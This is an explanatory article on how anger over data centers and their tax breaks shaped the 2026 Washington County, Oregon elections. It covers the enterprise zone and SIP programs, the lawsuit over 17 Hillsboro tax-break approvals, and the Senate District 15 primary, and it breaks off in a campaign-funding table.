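# Opposition to data centers in the November 2026 elections in Washington County, Oregon

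## Washington County, its data centers and the offices on the ballot

In November 2026, voters in Washington County, Oregon, just west of Portland, elected a group of progressive Democrats who had promised to restrain data centers, the buildings full of servers that store data and run online services, including AI. Kipperlyn Sinclair won a seat on the county commission. Diana Jackson, Karim Delgado and Dorian Russell, running together as Seeds of Change, won all three Hillsboro City Council races, and Myrna Muñoz and Tammy Carpenter won seats in the state legislature. The race for county chair took longer to settle. *Progressives dominate in Washington County elections* (OPB, 2026), published by Oregon's public broadcaster ten days after the vote, reported that Nafisa Fai led her fellow commissioner Pam Treece by only 363 votes. In *Fury over data centers drove progressives to flip Washington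 Co*, published in the Portland newspaper Street Roots on December 2, Brannan (2026) attributed the victories to public anger over the industry and its tax breaks, and described winners already deep in political wrangling a month before taking office.

### Why data centers came to Hillsboro

Most of the argument concerns Hillsboro, the county seat and Oregon's fifth-largest city. It is the center of the Silicon Forest, the local name for the technology cluster west of Portland. Missoula Current, a Montana news site, reported in the summer of 2026 that fiber-optic cables linking the West Coast to Asia converge underground there. Servers in Hillsboro therefore have a short path to networks across the Pacific. Willamette Week's *Data Center Backlash Decided an Oregon Senate Race in the Silicon Forest* (2026) lists cheap power, generous tax incentives and nearby technology firms as other reasons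 to build there. Those firms are also customers. The City of Hillsboro cites a 2025 study by the real estate company Jones Lang LaSalle, which found that 80 percent of the city's data centers support technology industries, with cloud computing and telecommunications making up the rest.

Oregon also has no sales tax. This saves data center owners a good deal of money, because servers make up much of a data center's cost and owners replace them every few years. Most other states would tax each purchase, though some exempt the industry. The city also had land ready. It says its 429 acres of data centers take up about 8 percent of its North Industrial Area, which implies a total of roughly 5,400 acres.

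Counts of the data centers differ. The 429 acres belong to 18 sites, built or under construction, that the City of Hillsboro counted in March 2026. Axios' *Oregon backlash to data centers grows*, from June, gives 21 sites on roughly 470 acres, also built or under construction. Willamette Week calls its 21 sites "active", which suggests that all were running. For water use in 2025, the city counted about 14, partly because another supplier serves some of Hillsboro. Counts can also differ because a site can hold several buildings, a building can hold several tenants, and construction can begin on a planned site between counts. In spring 2026, companies applied for tax breaks on four sites that were still vacant land. The difference between 18 and 21 is too small to affect anyone's argument, and it does not show that the number of sites grew.

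### Who decides what

No single office on the ballot controls data centers. The Hillsboro City Council writes the zoning code inside the city limits. Until 2026 that code had no category for data centers and classed them as "Industrial Services", according to an announcement by the City of Hillsboro. Most industrial zones allowed them, though the newest industrial areas, Jackson East and Meek, limited or barred them. Where data centers were allowed, developers filed a "Type II" application, which city staff decided after notifying the public, without a council vote. Opponents could appeal. Sinclair, a councilor at the time, wanted a "Type III" process with a public hearing and a recorded vote. "We are giving away our governing authority as elected officials," she told Missoula Current. In July 2026 the council agreed to require hearings for new projects.

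The county commission has similar zoning powers over unincorporated land, which is land outside any city. It could have halted new data center projects there but chose not to on September 1, 2026, as Megaw (2026) reported in *Washington County Will Not Pause New Data Center Projects for Now*. The county has a bigger role in tax breaks. Its assessor and the city must both approve each enterprise zone exemption, and the commission negotiates the larger agreements under the Strategic Investment Program (SIP). The next two parts explain these programs.

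The state holds most of the remaining authority. The legislature writes the tax law behind both programs, and in 2026 it passed HB 4084, which paused new enterprise zone tax breaks for data centers for about a year. The Oregon Public Utility Commission regulates electricity rates. A 2025 law, the POWER Act, required it to put large users such as data centers in their own rate class, so that households do not pay for the power lines and plants that the industry needs.

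The urban growth boundary is a line around the Portland area outside which most urban development is barred. Metro, the regional government, controls the boundary, but the legislature can move it by statute. The first version of Senate Bill 1586 would have added 1,700 acres near Hillsboro, but the bill's sponsor withdrew it in 2026.

This division of powers limits what any one winner could do. A county commissioner cannot rezone Hillsboro, and a city councilor cannot change an electricity rate. A state senator can act on nearly all of these issues, but only with the support of 15 colleagues.

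### How the elections work

The county commission consists of a chair elected countywide and four commissioners from districts. The seats are officially nonpartisan. All candidates for a seat compete in a single May primary, and if nobody wins a majority, the top two advance to a November runoff. Before the May 19 primary, Bartholomew (2026) wrote in *Growth, immigration are key factors in race for Washington County chair* that a runoff was likely because three candidates were running for chair. Fai and Treece, both Democrats, advanced to the runoff, eliminating Jenny Kamprath, a Republican Party official.

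So a November runoff can be between two Democrats, unlike the usual American contest between parties. The local press describes the rivals as progressives and moderates. Most people in both camps are Democrats, but the moderates are closer to business groups. Local chambers of commerce and the police officers' association backed Treece, while several unions and the county Democratic Party backed Fai.

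Legislative seats are partisan, so each party's voters pick a nominee in May and the nominees meet in November. In a heavily Democratic district, the May primary effectively decides the seat. Muñoz defeated the incumbent state senator, Janeen Sollman, in the May primary. Three of the six Hillsboro council seats were up for election in November.

### How an enterprise zone exemption works

An enterprise zone is an area where Oregon exempts new business investment from local property tax, usually for three to five years. Hillsboro set up its zone in 2006 and renewed it in 2017. The exemption covers new buildings and equipment, and the land under them stays taxable. For a data center the process ran like this until HB 4084 paused it on June 6, 2026:

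1. The city, as the zone's sponsor, draws the boundary and sets local conditions, and the state approves the zone. In the North Industrial Area a firm must invest at least $1 million. Its average wage must be at least 102 percent of Oregon's minimum wage, or 125 percent for the fourth and fifth years.
2. The firm applies, generally before any work begins, to the local zone manager, who in Hillsboro is the city's economic development director.
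3. If the firm wants the fourth and fifth years, it signs a written agreement with the city. The city must post the terms online for 21 days, but state law forbids it to publish the company's name.
4. The zone manager and the county assessor each have to authorize the firm, as the outline in Justia's *Oregon Administrative Rules*, an online copy of the state's regulations, sets out.
5. The firm builds and hires. A company new to Hillsboro has to add one full-time job, and one that is expanding has to add 10 percent to its workforce in the zone.
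6. The firm claims the exemption, and the assessor takes the new property off the tax bill. When the term ends, the property becomes taxable.

Much of the dispute in 2026 was over the fourth step. The City of Hillsboro holds that its staff must approve any application that meets the standards in force on the day it arrives. Public.Law's *ORS 285C.130*, a copy of the statute on assessors' duties, has the assessor "approve or deny" applications, which suggests more discretion, though presumably the assessor decides only whether the firm qualifies. Neither the city council nor the county commission voted on individual exemptions. The land use nonprofit 1000 Friends of Oregon has challenged the spring 2026 approvals in court, arguing among other things that staff lacked the authority to grant them.

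The city describes the exemption as temporary, and for a building it is, but replacement servers are a new investment and could qualify for their own exemption under whatever rules then apply. No asset can have the exemption twice, and the owner must pay tax on equipment for at least one year before replacing it. A company that replaced its servers every six years could, in principle, pay property tax on them in one year out of six. Seven of the 11 sites in the spring applications were existing data centers whose owners or tenants planned to reinvest.

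In return, the company pays fees, which are listed in the City of Hillsboro's *Hillsboro Enterprise Zone Program* (2025). The main one, the community service fee, depends on how much tax the company avoids for each job at the site. If that is below $20,000, the company pays nothing for three years and then 25 percent of the avoided tax. Otherwise it pays 33 percent for three years and 50 percent in the last two. A separate school support fee adds 15 percent in years four and five.

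Suppose a hypothetical company builds a new data center with a taxable value of $500 million, including the building and servers. The combined property tax rate in most of Hillsboro was $16.4062 per $1,000 in 2025–26, according to Washington County's *Summary of Assessment and Tax Roll*, though some parts of the city paid $15.8307. At the higher rate, the annual tax would be $8,203,100. With 25 employees, the company would avoid about $328,000 in tax per job, far above the threshold. It would need 411 employees to fall below the threshold.

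| | Each of years 1–3 | Each of years 4–5 | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property tax forgone | $8,203,100 | $8,203,100 | $41,015,500 |
| Community service fee | $2,707,023 | $4,101,550 | $16,324,169 |
| School support fee | $0 | $1,230,465 | $2,460,930 |
| Tax forgone, less fees | $5,496,077 | $2,871,085 | $22,230,401 |

The company would also pay a one-time application fee of $50,000. The fees come to about 46 percent of the forgone tax, which is more than critics of the program usually mention, but most of that money does not go where the tax would have gone. The school support fee goes to local school districts and the State School Fund. The much larger community service fee pays for job training, scholarships and help for small businesses, and the city says it does not fund general services.

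Based on the breakdown for one Hillsboro tax area in Washington County's *Detail of Code Area Consolidated Billing Rates*, about $3.0 million of the $8.2 million a year would have gone to the Hillsboro School District, $2.5 million to the city and $1.4 million to the county. Oregon pays for school operations through a statewide formula that counts local property tax, so most of a loss in Hillsboro spreads across the state's schools. Carpenter, who sat on the school board in neighboring Beaverton, could therefore present Hillsboro's tax breaks as a problem for her own district.

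The illustration also holds the taxable value flat for five years. Servers lose value quickly, so without new purchases the lost tax would fall in later years. Taxable value in Oregon is also usually lower than market value. The City of Hillsboro says that 12 data center companies and tenants had property with a market value of $7.2 billion exempted in 2025. At the full rate, that would be $118 million a year in lost tax, but press estimates are lower. Axios gives $84 million, a figure from the lawsuit, and Willamette Week gives $85 million. The difference between market and taxable value probably explains most of the gap.

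### How a SIP agreement works

The SIP, which dates from 1993, is for much larger projects and lasts 15 years. Washington County's *Strategic Investment Program Overview* describes the procedure. A company approaches the county to negotiate, and the city joins the talks if the site lies within its limits. The county works with an independent firm on an economic impact analysis and holds a public hearing. A majority of the county commission must then approve the agreement, as must the city council if a city is involved, and the Oregon Business Development Commission makes the final decision. Elected officials can therefore refuse a SIP agreement they think is a bad bargain, but they can't refuse an enterprise zone application on that ground.

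The Strategic Investment Program also taxes property differently, with the company paying full property tax on the first part of its investment and none on the rest. According to figures presented to the Oregon Legislature in 2023, the taxable part was $25 million for a project of up to $500 million, $50 million for one of up to $1 billion, and $100 million above that. It grows by 3 percent a year, according to *Strategic Investment Program*, a guide from Greater Portland Inc, the region's business recruitment agency. The company also pays a community service fee of 25 percent of the tax it avoids, up to a cap of $3 million a year that rises with inflation. At Hillsboro's rate, a company reaches the cap once about $730 million of its property is exempt. Beyond that, the county and city get more only if they negotiate for it.

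Washington County credits its SIP agreements with over $50 billion of investment and more than 19,000 jobs created or kept since 1993. Those totals cover every industry that has used the program, so it is unclear how much of either came from data centers. In July 2026, Hillsboro's council paused new SIP agreements for 180 days, which suggests it thought the program could matter to data centers.

### The arguments for and against

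Supporters first cite the jobs and revenue that data centers bring. Data centers employ electricians, plumbers and other building trades during construction, and refitting old sites brings back some of that work. The City of Hillsboro cites an estimate by the accounting firm PwC that the industry had 9,310 direct jobs in Oregon in 2023 and supported another 38,380 indirectly. The city also cites what the fees have paid for, including support for about 4,648 first-generation and low-income students at Portland Community College. Data centers paid about $61.1 million in property tax in 2025, on land and on whatever was not exempt. That sum should grow as exemptions expire, unless owners replace the newly taxable equipment with new equipment that is exempt.

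PwC's job figures are for the whole state, and the indirect ones depend on a model of how wages and purchases spread through the economy. A data center usually employs a couple of dozen people, according to Missoula Current, on a site where a factory might employ hundreds. The small number of jobs is probably the opponents' best point, since the enterprise zone program exists to bring jobs but requires a new company to hire only one person.

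Farmers object to the loss of soil. The Willamette Valley has some of the most fertile ground in the world, and once a builder strips off the few inches of topsoil, it can't be restored within a lifetime. Aaron Nichols, who farms near Hillsboro, told Missoula Current that he paid a little over half a million dollars for 30 acres and a small house 12 years earlier. A bare 40-acre parcel nearby was now on sale for $8 million, more than any farm can earn back. Data centers occupy 429 acres, a small part of the county, and the city had already marked much land of this kind for industry. The larger worry is where the next sites will go, which is why the growth boundary mattered so much in the campaign.

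The opponents have a weaker case on water. The City of Hillsboro reports that data centers used about 111 million gallons in 2025, or 1.76 percent of the city's demand. One solar panel factory, now closed, used about 150 million gallons a year. The data center figure leaves out sites in the part of Hillsboro that buys its water from another district, but those sites would have to use a great deal of water to make the opponents' case much stronger.

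Power bills are harder to judge. Carpenter, who canvassed tens of thousands of homes with her volunteers, said that residents often raised data centers after seeing their electricity bills go up. The POWER Act should eventually protect them. But in June 2026, the year after the legislature passed it, state regulators paused a proposed 29 percent rate increase for data centers that had come out of the act, Willamette Week reported. Households were still waiting for relief at that point.

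Neither side of the tax debate can establish whether the data centers would have come without tax breaks. Washington County says of its SIP projects that large companies would be unlikely to invest there without an agreement, so there would be no new revenue to lose. Jim Scherzinger, a former director of the state's Legislative Revenue Office, disagrees about data centers. He told Willamette Week that demand had become so strong that land, water and the absence of a sales tax should be enough to attract them, and that local governments "may have paid more than they needed to." The spring 2026 applications lend his view some support, because every one was for a site that a company had already bought for a data center or was already running as one. But those companies may have bought the land because they expected the exemption, and they hurried to claim it before the deadline.

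## The 17 tax-break approvals of spring 2026 and the lawsuit against them

The deadline those companies hurried to meet came from HB 4084, a bill that would originally have lengthened their tax breaks. It was Governor Tina Kotek's main economic proposal for the 2026 legislative session. Kotek, a Democrat running for reelection, wanted Oregon to rise in national rankings of business-friendly states. Her bill set up faster permits for up to 15 large projects and let some enterprise zone exemptions last up to 10 years instead of five.

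In the previous tax year, data centers made up less than 10 percent of the 155 companies in the standard program but received two-thirds of its $68 million in tax breaks, according to Portland Tribune's *Oregon would temporarily bar expanded tax benefits for data centers* (2026). In late February, Kotek said she would not support excluding them. Jeff Golden, a Democratic state senator, had planned to propose the exclusion in a committee he co-chaired, but the bill disappeared from the committee's agenda, according to KLCC's *Data centers are cut — for now — from a bill* (2026).

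The bill resurfaced in a budget committee, where Representative Nancy Nathanson, another Democrat, proposed a temporary pause for data centers. A subcommittee approved it on March 2, and Kotek's office endorsed it the same day. Kotek retreated after The Oregonian, the Portland daily, reported on who benefited from the programs, according to Route Fifty's *Pro-data center industry group behind ad campaign in Oregon, six other states* (2026).

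Business groups and construction unions opposed the pause, as did Mark Morgan, who manages an enterprise zone around Hermiston in eastern Oregon. In *HB4084*, a letter to legislators, Morgan (2026) predicted that local governments and schools would have less tax revenue in the long run. That would be true if the pause drove away data centers that would later have paid full tax. McDonald (2026), in *HB 4084 C Staff Measure Summary*, recorded one vote against the amended bill in the full budget committee, from Janeen Sollman, the Hillsboro senator who lost her primary that May. Sollman complained that she had recently been pressured to take expanded enterprise zones out of her own bill on industrial development. The House passed HB 4084 by 50 votes to 5 on March 4, and the Senate passed it by 21 to 8 two days later.

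Under the Oregon Legislature's *House Amendments to B-Engrossed House Bill 4084* (2026), officials may not authorize a data center for a standard enterprise zone exemption until 90 days after the 2027 session ends, probably in fall 2027. The amendments also bar any extension of a data center's exemption beyond three years. That limit has no expiry date, so unless legislators change the law again, longer exemptions will remain unavailable to data centers after the pause ends.

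The act took effect on the 91st day after the 2026 session, which was June 5 according to the state's record and June 6 according to the city. The pause applied to authorizations from that day on. A company that completed the process in the three months between the act's passage and that day kept the old terms, including the possibility of a five-year tax break.

### Who applied and who signed

Eight companies filed 17 applications in Hillsboro. The list below comes from 1000 Friends of Oregon's *Petition for Writ of Review* (2026), which opened the lawsuit. Most of the contract dates are approximate.

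| Applicant | Applications | Contracts signed, 2026 | Years of exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTT Global Data Centers | 6 | April 27 | Six periods, from 2036–2041 to 2046–2051 |
| CoreWeave | 3 | May 1 | 2030–2036 (two), 2031–2037 |
| QTS | 2 | May 6 | 2031–2036, perhaps others |
| SI POR03E and SI POR03F | 2 | April 6 | 2030–2035, 2031–2036 |
| Adobe | 1 | April 22 | 2026–2032 |
| Dropbox | 1 | May 8 | 2029–2033 |
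| Flexential | 1 | April 15 | 2033–2037 |
| Nvidia | 1 | April 28 | 2027–2031 |

Adobe, Dropbox and Nvidia are technology companies. CoreWeave rents out computing power for AI, and most of the others are data center developers or operators.

NTT's six contracts are the ones that extend into the 2050s. All six are for one property on Jackson School Road, which *Hillsboro data center fight heads to court* (Bartholomew, 2026) described as farmland. Each contract lasts five years, and they start two years apart, so they overlap. No asset can have the exemption twice, so the contracts must cover different buildings or equipment, presumably successive phases of one campus.

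The Corvallis Advocate's *Politicians Join State's Largest Teachers' Union to Sue Oregon Municipalities* (2026), a reprinted Oregon Capital Chronicle story, attributes to the plaintiffs a claim of 25 years of back-to-back waivers, but the dates in the petition don't support it. At least some of NTT's property would be exempt for 15 years, from 2036 to 2051, and 25 years is the time from the signing to the end of the last contract. Even so, the city agreed in April 2026 to exempt equipment that the company would install a decade or two later, and that in many cases nobody can have designed yet.

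Dan Dias, the city's economic and community development director, signed many of its decisions as zone manager. Eric Olson, the county's director of assessment and taxation, signed many of the county's. The plaintiffs say the city approved all 17 applications in writing on about May 27, and the county on about June 4, the day before the pause began. Their lawyers said they reasonably believed those two dates were correct and expected further evidence to support them.

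### What the public knew

The notices that the city had to post online did not name the companies, so readers would have had trouble telling which company was getting which tax break. The deals became widely known in May, when The Oregonian published *Hillsboro is promising data center tax breaks into the 2050s*.

The City of Hillsboro's *Q&A* (2026), published on May 8, gave the number of applications, companies and sites, and said that each application covered three to five years. That is accurate for each contract, but the Q&A left out that one company had signed six of them for the same property. The city also said it did not expect any application filed after May 7 to complete the process in time.

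Later in May, Mayor Beach Pace indicated that the long-running agreements were on hold until June, and possibly indefinitely, according to Daily Tidings' *Hillsboro Data Centers Face New Scrutiny Over Millions in Oregon Tax Breaks*. This is hard to reconcile with the plaintiffs' claim that the city issued written approvals on May 27, the day after the council met in closed session for legal advice on the tax-break requests. Pace may have meant that only new agreements were on hold, but that would have made little difference because the city considered it already too late for anyone else to apply.

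### The city's defense

The legislature had left the old rules in force until June, and the city says its staff had "no discretion" to deny an application that met them. Patrick Preston, a spokesperson for the city manager, told the Capital Chronicle that rejecting qualifying applications before June would have been illegal. City officials say local governments could refuse such applications only if the state gave them the power to do so.

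This defense is reasonable for the first three years of an exemption but weaker for the fourth and fifth. The Oregon Legislature's *Proposed Amendments to B-Engrossed House Bill 4084* (2026) reproduces the existing law, which provided that a company and the zone's sponsor "may enter into a written agreement" to go beyond three years. "May" normally leaves both sides free to decline. The city could reply that the council had already decided when to offer the longer term and that staff had to treat every applicant alike, but then the council would be responsible instead of the staff. The council sets local zone policy, although the city says the state must approve it, and three months would have been a short time to change it.

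The lawsuit came to center on whether the state let staff approve exemptions that start after the program ends. A duty to approve qualifying applications doesn't settle that question.

### What the dollar figures count

Reports about the approvals often mention $84 million or $85 million. Both figures are estimates of the tax that data centers avoided in a single tax year under exemptions they already had, not of the tax they would avoid under the 17 deals.

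The $84 million figure comes from The Oregonian's analysis of county data. The Portland Tribune article reports the result as $7.6 million for each of 11 companies in Hillsboro, or $83.6 million in total. Each company has about 26 full-time employees, so this is nearly $300,000 per job. KLCC reports $85 million for data centers in standard enterprise zones generally, up from about $45 million the year before. *Data Centers*, a page by Tualatin Riverkeepers, one of the plaintiff groups, gives the same $85 million for Hillsboro alone. Both figures could be roughly right if nearly all the data centers in the standard program are in Hillsboro.

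| Figure | Area | What it counts in one year |
|---|---|---|
| $84–85 million | Hillsboro, or all standard zones | Enterprise zone tax breaks for data centers |
| Nearly $90 million | Washington County | Enterprise zone tax breaks for tech companies |
| $117–125 million | Hillsboro | A local editor's estimate of data center tax breaks |
| $450–457 million | All of Oregon | Data center tax breaks under every program |

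The third figure comes from Dirk Knudsen, editor of the Hillsboro Herald, and 1000 Friends of Oregon used it when announcing the lawsuit. It is close to the $118 million that Hillsboro's tax rate would yield on the full market value of the exempt property, so Knudsen may have used market values instead of the lower taxable values the county would use. None of these figures appear to subtract the fees that companies pay in return.

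Brannan wrote in December that local governments had promised data centers nearly half a billion dollars in secretive tax breaks "in 2026 alone." That is almost certainly the statewide figure for one year, though in an article about Washington County it could be mistaken for the value of Hillsboro's new deals. Oregon Center for Public Policy's *We've Been Very Foolish* (2026) puts property tax breaks for data centers across Oregon at about $450 million for the year. Tax Fairness Oregon, an advocacy group, puts data centers' total tax breaks at more than $457 million, up from $330 million a year earlier. The $450 million figure also appears in the headline of an earlier Street Roots article, Brannan's *How revelations like $450M tax breaks created a powerful opposition movement* (2026).

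If that is the source of the number, Hillsboro accounts for a little under a fifth of it. Most of the rest went to data centers elsewhere in Oregon. Many of the tax breaks must have been promised before 2026, since the companies were already receiving them.

The 17 approvals could conceivably cost as much over their whole lives if they averaged $26 million each. The hypothetical $500 million data center described earlier would avoid $41 million in taxes over five years, before fees. But the total depends on how much the companies build, and NTT's exemptions do not begin for a decade, so the Corvallis Advocate's "hundreds of millions of dollars" is about as precise as an estimate can be.

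### The case against the approvals

1000 Friends of Oregon sued in Washington County Circuit Court on June 22, along with three other organizations and eight individuals. The other organizations were Tax Fairness Oregon, the environmental group Tualatin Riverkeepers and the Oregon Education Association, a union of about 41,000 educators. The individuals included the farmers Aaron Nichols and Jacob Roloff. Two candidates in the November elections, Kipperlyn Sinclair and Tammy Carpenter, also sued, both in a personal capacity. Sinclair, who was then running for the county commission, sat on the council of the city she was suing. Carpenter, a legislative candidate, sat on Beaverton's school board, which had cut 88.5 licensed staff positions and closed an elementary school.

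The defendants are the city, the county, Dias, Olson and City Manager Robby Hammond. The companies are also parties because they could lose their contracts, but the claims concern what the officials did.

The plaintiffs sought a writ of review, in which a judge examines a local decision for legal errors, such as exceeding legal authority or skipping a required step. They also asked for a declaratory judgment, a ruling on the parties' legal rights, in case the judge would not decide some point under the writ. Sinclair argued publicly that the zone subverts the program's purpose by joining wealthy industrial areas to poorer neighborhoods. The judge decides only whether the approvals were lawful, so they could stand even if the tax breaks are bad policy.

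The plaintiffs argue that staff had no authority to promise exemptions beyond the life of the program. The council renewed Hillsboro's zone for 10 years in 2017, and state law ends all existing enterprise zones on June 30, 2032. The plaintiffs apply this argument to every contract, but it is much stronger for some than for others. Any five-year exemption that begins late in a zone's life will outlast the zone, and a judge may hesitate to strike down all such exemptions. But NTT's first exemption would begin in 2036, four years after the program ends, and Flexential's would begin in 2033. Nvidia's would end by 2031, so the plaintiffs would have to rely on the zone's own expiry in 2027 to defeat it.

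The plaintiffs allege that the notice was faulty because the city never posted the complete terms of the contracts and authorizations for 21 days. The dispute is probably more about what the city posted than how long it was posted. Even the last contract, Dropbox's, was signed about 19 days before the city's alleged approval and 27 days before the county's. Ordinarily a city could fix a faulty notice by posting the documents again and repeating the approval. The plaintiffs argue that HB 4084 rules this out because officials can no longer authorize data centers. If they are right, the companies could lose the exemptions over an error that would normally delay them a few weeks.

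The plaintiffs also say the officials skipped findings that state law required, including that a project would significantly enhance the local economy and increase employment in the zone. This matters to the city's defense because, if the law did require such a finding, staff had to use some judgment. A data center with two dozen employees would not obviously have met that standard.

The city and county have said little publicly about these claims. A county spokesperson told Bartholomew that the county had reviewed the applications "consistent with the law" and would not comment further during the litigation. The plaintiffs' lawyers scheduled a public webinar on the case for August 25. No ruling was known as of early December 2026.

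### What a ruling could change

The plaintiffs want the judge to annul the contracts and authorizations and award them their legal costs. They are not asking for past taxes. "You can't go back," Jody Wiser, the president of Tax Fairness Oregon, told the Capital Chronicle. Udinmwen's *Oregon residents organize against data center tax breaks* (2026), published by TechRadar, has a page title about clawing back $85 million, but that money comes from older exemptions, which would continue whatever the judge decides.

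A victory would not stop construction either, because the 17 applications are for tax breaks, and permission to build comes through a separate land use process. Willamette Week's headline, *Opponents sue to block 17 proposed data centers in Hillsboro* (2026), suggests otherwise, and Missoula Current described the approvals as 17 new data centers, but seven of the 11 sites already had working data centers. OPB's *Hillsboro approves data center moratorium* (2026) reported in July that companies kept filing development applications after the state paused the tax breaks. Losing an exemption might persuade a company to build less or go elsewhere, but a company with its permits could still build.

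Annulling all 17 approvals would also be slow to benefit schools, because only Adobe's and Nvidia's exemptions begin before 2029. It would do almost nothing to reduce the Beaverton school district's $16.6 million shortfall for the 2026–27 school year. The larger sums would come in the 2030s and 2040s, if the companies built what they had planned.

Companies that lost their exemptions could still apply to the Strategic Investment Program (SIP), which HB 4084 left open, according to *New Oregon Law Impacts Data Center Development Statewide* (2026), a client note from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. But a SIP agreement needs a vote of elected officials, and in July Hillsboro paused new agreements for 180 days. Once the state's pause ends, companies could also reapply for an enterprise zone exemption, which would last at most three years. By then Hillsboro's zone will have reached the end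 of its 10-year term, which is June 30, 2027, under the plaintiffs' reading of the law. The city council, including the three Seeds of Change winners, would have to renew the zone before any company could get a new exemption there.

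## The legislative races: Myrna Muñoz and Tammy Carpenter

On May 19, a month before the lawsuit, Myrna Muñoz beat the incumbent, Janeen Sollman, in the Democratic primary for Senate District 15, which includes Hillsboro and Forest Grove. The vote was 51.7 percent to 46.1 percent, according to Willamette Week, and a third candidate, Nelly Donis-Purcell, took most of the rest. Muñoz is a former educator and a democratic socialist who works for the Oregon Department of Education. Sollman had served on a school board and in the Oregon House before joining the Senate in 2022. *What does the primary's biggest legislative upset say* (VanderHart, 2026) noted that no Democratic legislator in Oregon had lost to a challenger from the same party since 2018.

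Sollman led the first count on election night by 3,356 votes to 2,873, according to News in the Grove's *Sollman holds early lead over Muñoz in SD 15 Dem primary* (2026). Willamette Week's *Sollman Narrowly Leads Labor-Backed Challenger in Battle to Retain Senate Seat* (2026) pointed out that evening that progressives tend to vote late, and Sollman conceded two days later. Muñoz eventually led by nearly 800 votes out of roughly 14,000, so she must have won the later ballots by about 57 percent to 41.

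### What SB 1586 would have done

Muñoz centered her campaign on opposing a bill that Sollman had already withdrawn. Sollman introduced SB 1586, which she called the Oregon JOBS Act, in January 2026. She wanted Oregon to compete for advanced manufacturers, such as makers of semiconductors and biotechnology products, and argued that it lacked large industrial sites to offer them. The Oregon Legislature's *Senate Bill 1586* (2026) lists 36 sponsors from both parties, two-fifths of the legislature. One was Representative Lesly Muñoz, whose sister Myrna testified against the bill.

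The first version of SB 1586 would have put 1,700 acres of farmland north of Hillsboro inside the urban growth boundary. In a 2014 deal, the city had agreed to leave this land to farming for 50 years in exchange for 1,000 acres for industry elsewhere (Figueroa, 2026, *Oregon senators court tech development near Hillsboro over farm group objections*). The legislature wrote the deal into law, so only the legislature could undo it. The bill would have done that without the long public process that usually comes before an expansion.

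In February, Sollman announced a compromise with Hillsboro and Metro that cut the addition to 373 acres. Her *02/13/2026 Senate District 15 Newsletter* (Sollman, 2026) told constituents that the other 1,400 acres or so would return to the regular land use process. This was accurate but described the change favorably. *SB 1586 -4,-5* (Oregon Legislature, 2026), a committee slide deck, shows that those acres would have become urban reserves, which Metro can bring inside the boundary later. Existing law made them rural reserves, which protected them for decades. The compromise would therefore have slowed development on most of the land but still removed its protection.

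The bill banned data centers on the new industrial land "except as an accessory to or part of" another permitted use, such as a chip factory. Sollman told a Senate hearing that a complete ban was unrealistic because semiconductor and biotechnology companies need their own data centers. Nellie McAdams, who directs the Oregon Agricultural Trust, replied that the bill did not limit the number or acreage of these data centers, so a small factory could have a great many servers.

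Rob Harris, the president of the Hillsboro City Council and a lawyer for 40 years, supported the bill but warned that a manufacturer could build a data center, use part of it and rent out the rest while claiming that it planned to expand (Harris, *Testimony in Support of SB 1586 with Proposed Amendments*, 2026). He asked legislators to define "accessory to" and "part of", and to forbid companies on the site from selling data center services to unrelated businesses. Five days later, Sollman requested an amendment that kept the exception in the same words (Oregon Legislature, *Proposed Amendments to Senate Bill 1586*, 2026).

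The bill's tax provisions got less attention, though they might have been worth more to the industry than the land. According to the *SB 1586 Staff Measure Summary* (Easton, 2026), the original bill would have extended standard enterprise zone exemptions to as much as 10 years, as Governor Kotek's HB 4084 also proposed, and made the school support fee optional. Data centers, already the program's main beneficiaries, could have gained from these changes without any new farmland. Sollman's later amendment dropped the extension.

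She gave up the bill on March 3, in the last week of the session. In a Facebook post quoted in *Hillsboro will not get more industrial land for high tech, data centers* (Figueroa, 2026), she cited the feedback she had received and the short time left to pass the bill. There had been so much feedback that the committee twice had to extend public testimony. *Opposition to Data Centers is Growing* (Thompson and Stang, 2026) credits the Hillsboro Herald's editor, Dirk Knudsen, with rallying opponents to file more than a thousand objections.

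### Sollman's record of regulating the industry

A year earlier, Sollman had helped pass the POWER Act, or HB 3546, which gave data centers and other large electricity users their own rate class. The class covers customers that demand more than 20 megawatts, roughly as much as a small city. Plural Policy's *HB 3546* (2025), a summary on a bill-tracking site, says the rates for this class must cover the cost of serving it and limit the risk to other customers. Utilities must also sign contracts with these users.

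Sollman was a chief sponsor of the act. Her committee approved it three to two, with Sollman in favor, and she was responsible for presenting it on the Senate floor (Reiley, *HB 3546 B Staff Measure Summary*, 2025). The Senate then passed it on a party-line vote (Forest Grove News-Times, *Bill to protect residential electricity customers from subsidizing data center demand*, 2025).

The law lowered household electricity bills too late to help her in the primary. On July 7, 2026, seven weeks after the vote, state regulators ended their pause and approved the 29 percent increase for data centers served by Portland General Electric (Oregon Public Utility Commission, *PUC Approves PGE Rate Updates Resulting In Higher Bills For Data Centers*, 2026). The utility's residential bills fell by 1.3 percent, or about $1.91 a month for a typical customer, according to OPB (2026). Many voters might not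 have noticed so small a cut even if it had come before the primary. Thompson and Stang reported that by 2024 most Oregonians were paying about 50 percent more for electricity than in 2020.

Sollman objected to her opponents' claim that she wanted to turn 1,700 acres of rich farmland into data centers. "It's a totally unfair characterization of my record," she told VanderHart. She was largely right about the land. She had cut the immediate expansion by more than three-quarters before withdrawing the bill, and no version allowed stand-alone data centers there, though her opponents could fairly say that the exception was too loose.

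Her defense on tax breaks is weaker. She told VanderHart that she dropped the longer exemptions because she was listening to the community, and that she voted against HB 4084 over similar concerns. That is hard to reconcile with her complaint in March, which the Portland Tribune reported, about pressure to remove the same exemptions from her own bill. The version of HB 4084 she opposed already contained the pause for data centers. She may well have had both reasons, but voters who doubted her on this point had some grounds to do so.

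### The campaign against her

Muñoz called for a moratorium on data centers in Washington County and raised the issue in her speeches, mailers and online advertisements. In one advertisement, she said that land could not be used for anything else once it had a data center on it. "It's poisoned now," she said. Willamette Week reported that the advertisement ran half a million times in the five weeks before the election. That is a lot for a race with 14,000 votes, though one person could have seen it dozens of times. Construction does ruin farmland for generations, but her claim was overstated because another industry could still use the site.

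A few days before the vote, the campaign released an advertisement with the actor and activist Jane Fonda, who described the race as a "high-stakes local battle over data center expansion". It got more than 50,000 views, a tenth of the other advertisement's showings. It probably mattered more as a sign that people far outside Hillsboro had taken an interest than for the number of people it reached.

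Muñoz had awkward connections too. Her sister had sponsored SB 1586, and critics pointed out that her husband worked for Currie & Brown, a project management firm that helps build data centers. Neither connection seems to have hurt her much.

Most of the known money behind her came from groups whose quarrels with Sollman were about something else. VanderHart and Willamette Week give these figures:

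| Group | Support for Muñoz or spending against Sollman | Main grievance |
|---|---|---|
| Service Employees International Union (SEIU) | About $150,000 | Her vote against unemployment pay for strikers |
| Oregon Education Association | More than $76,000 | Her school funding bill |
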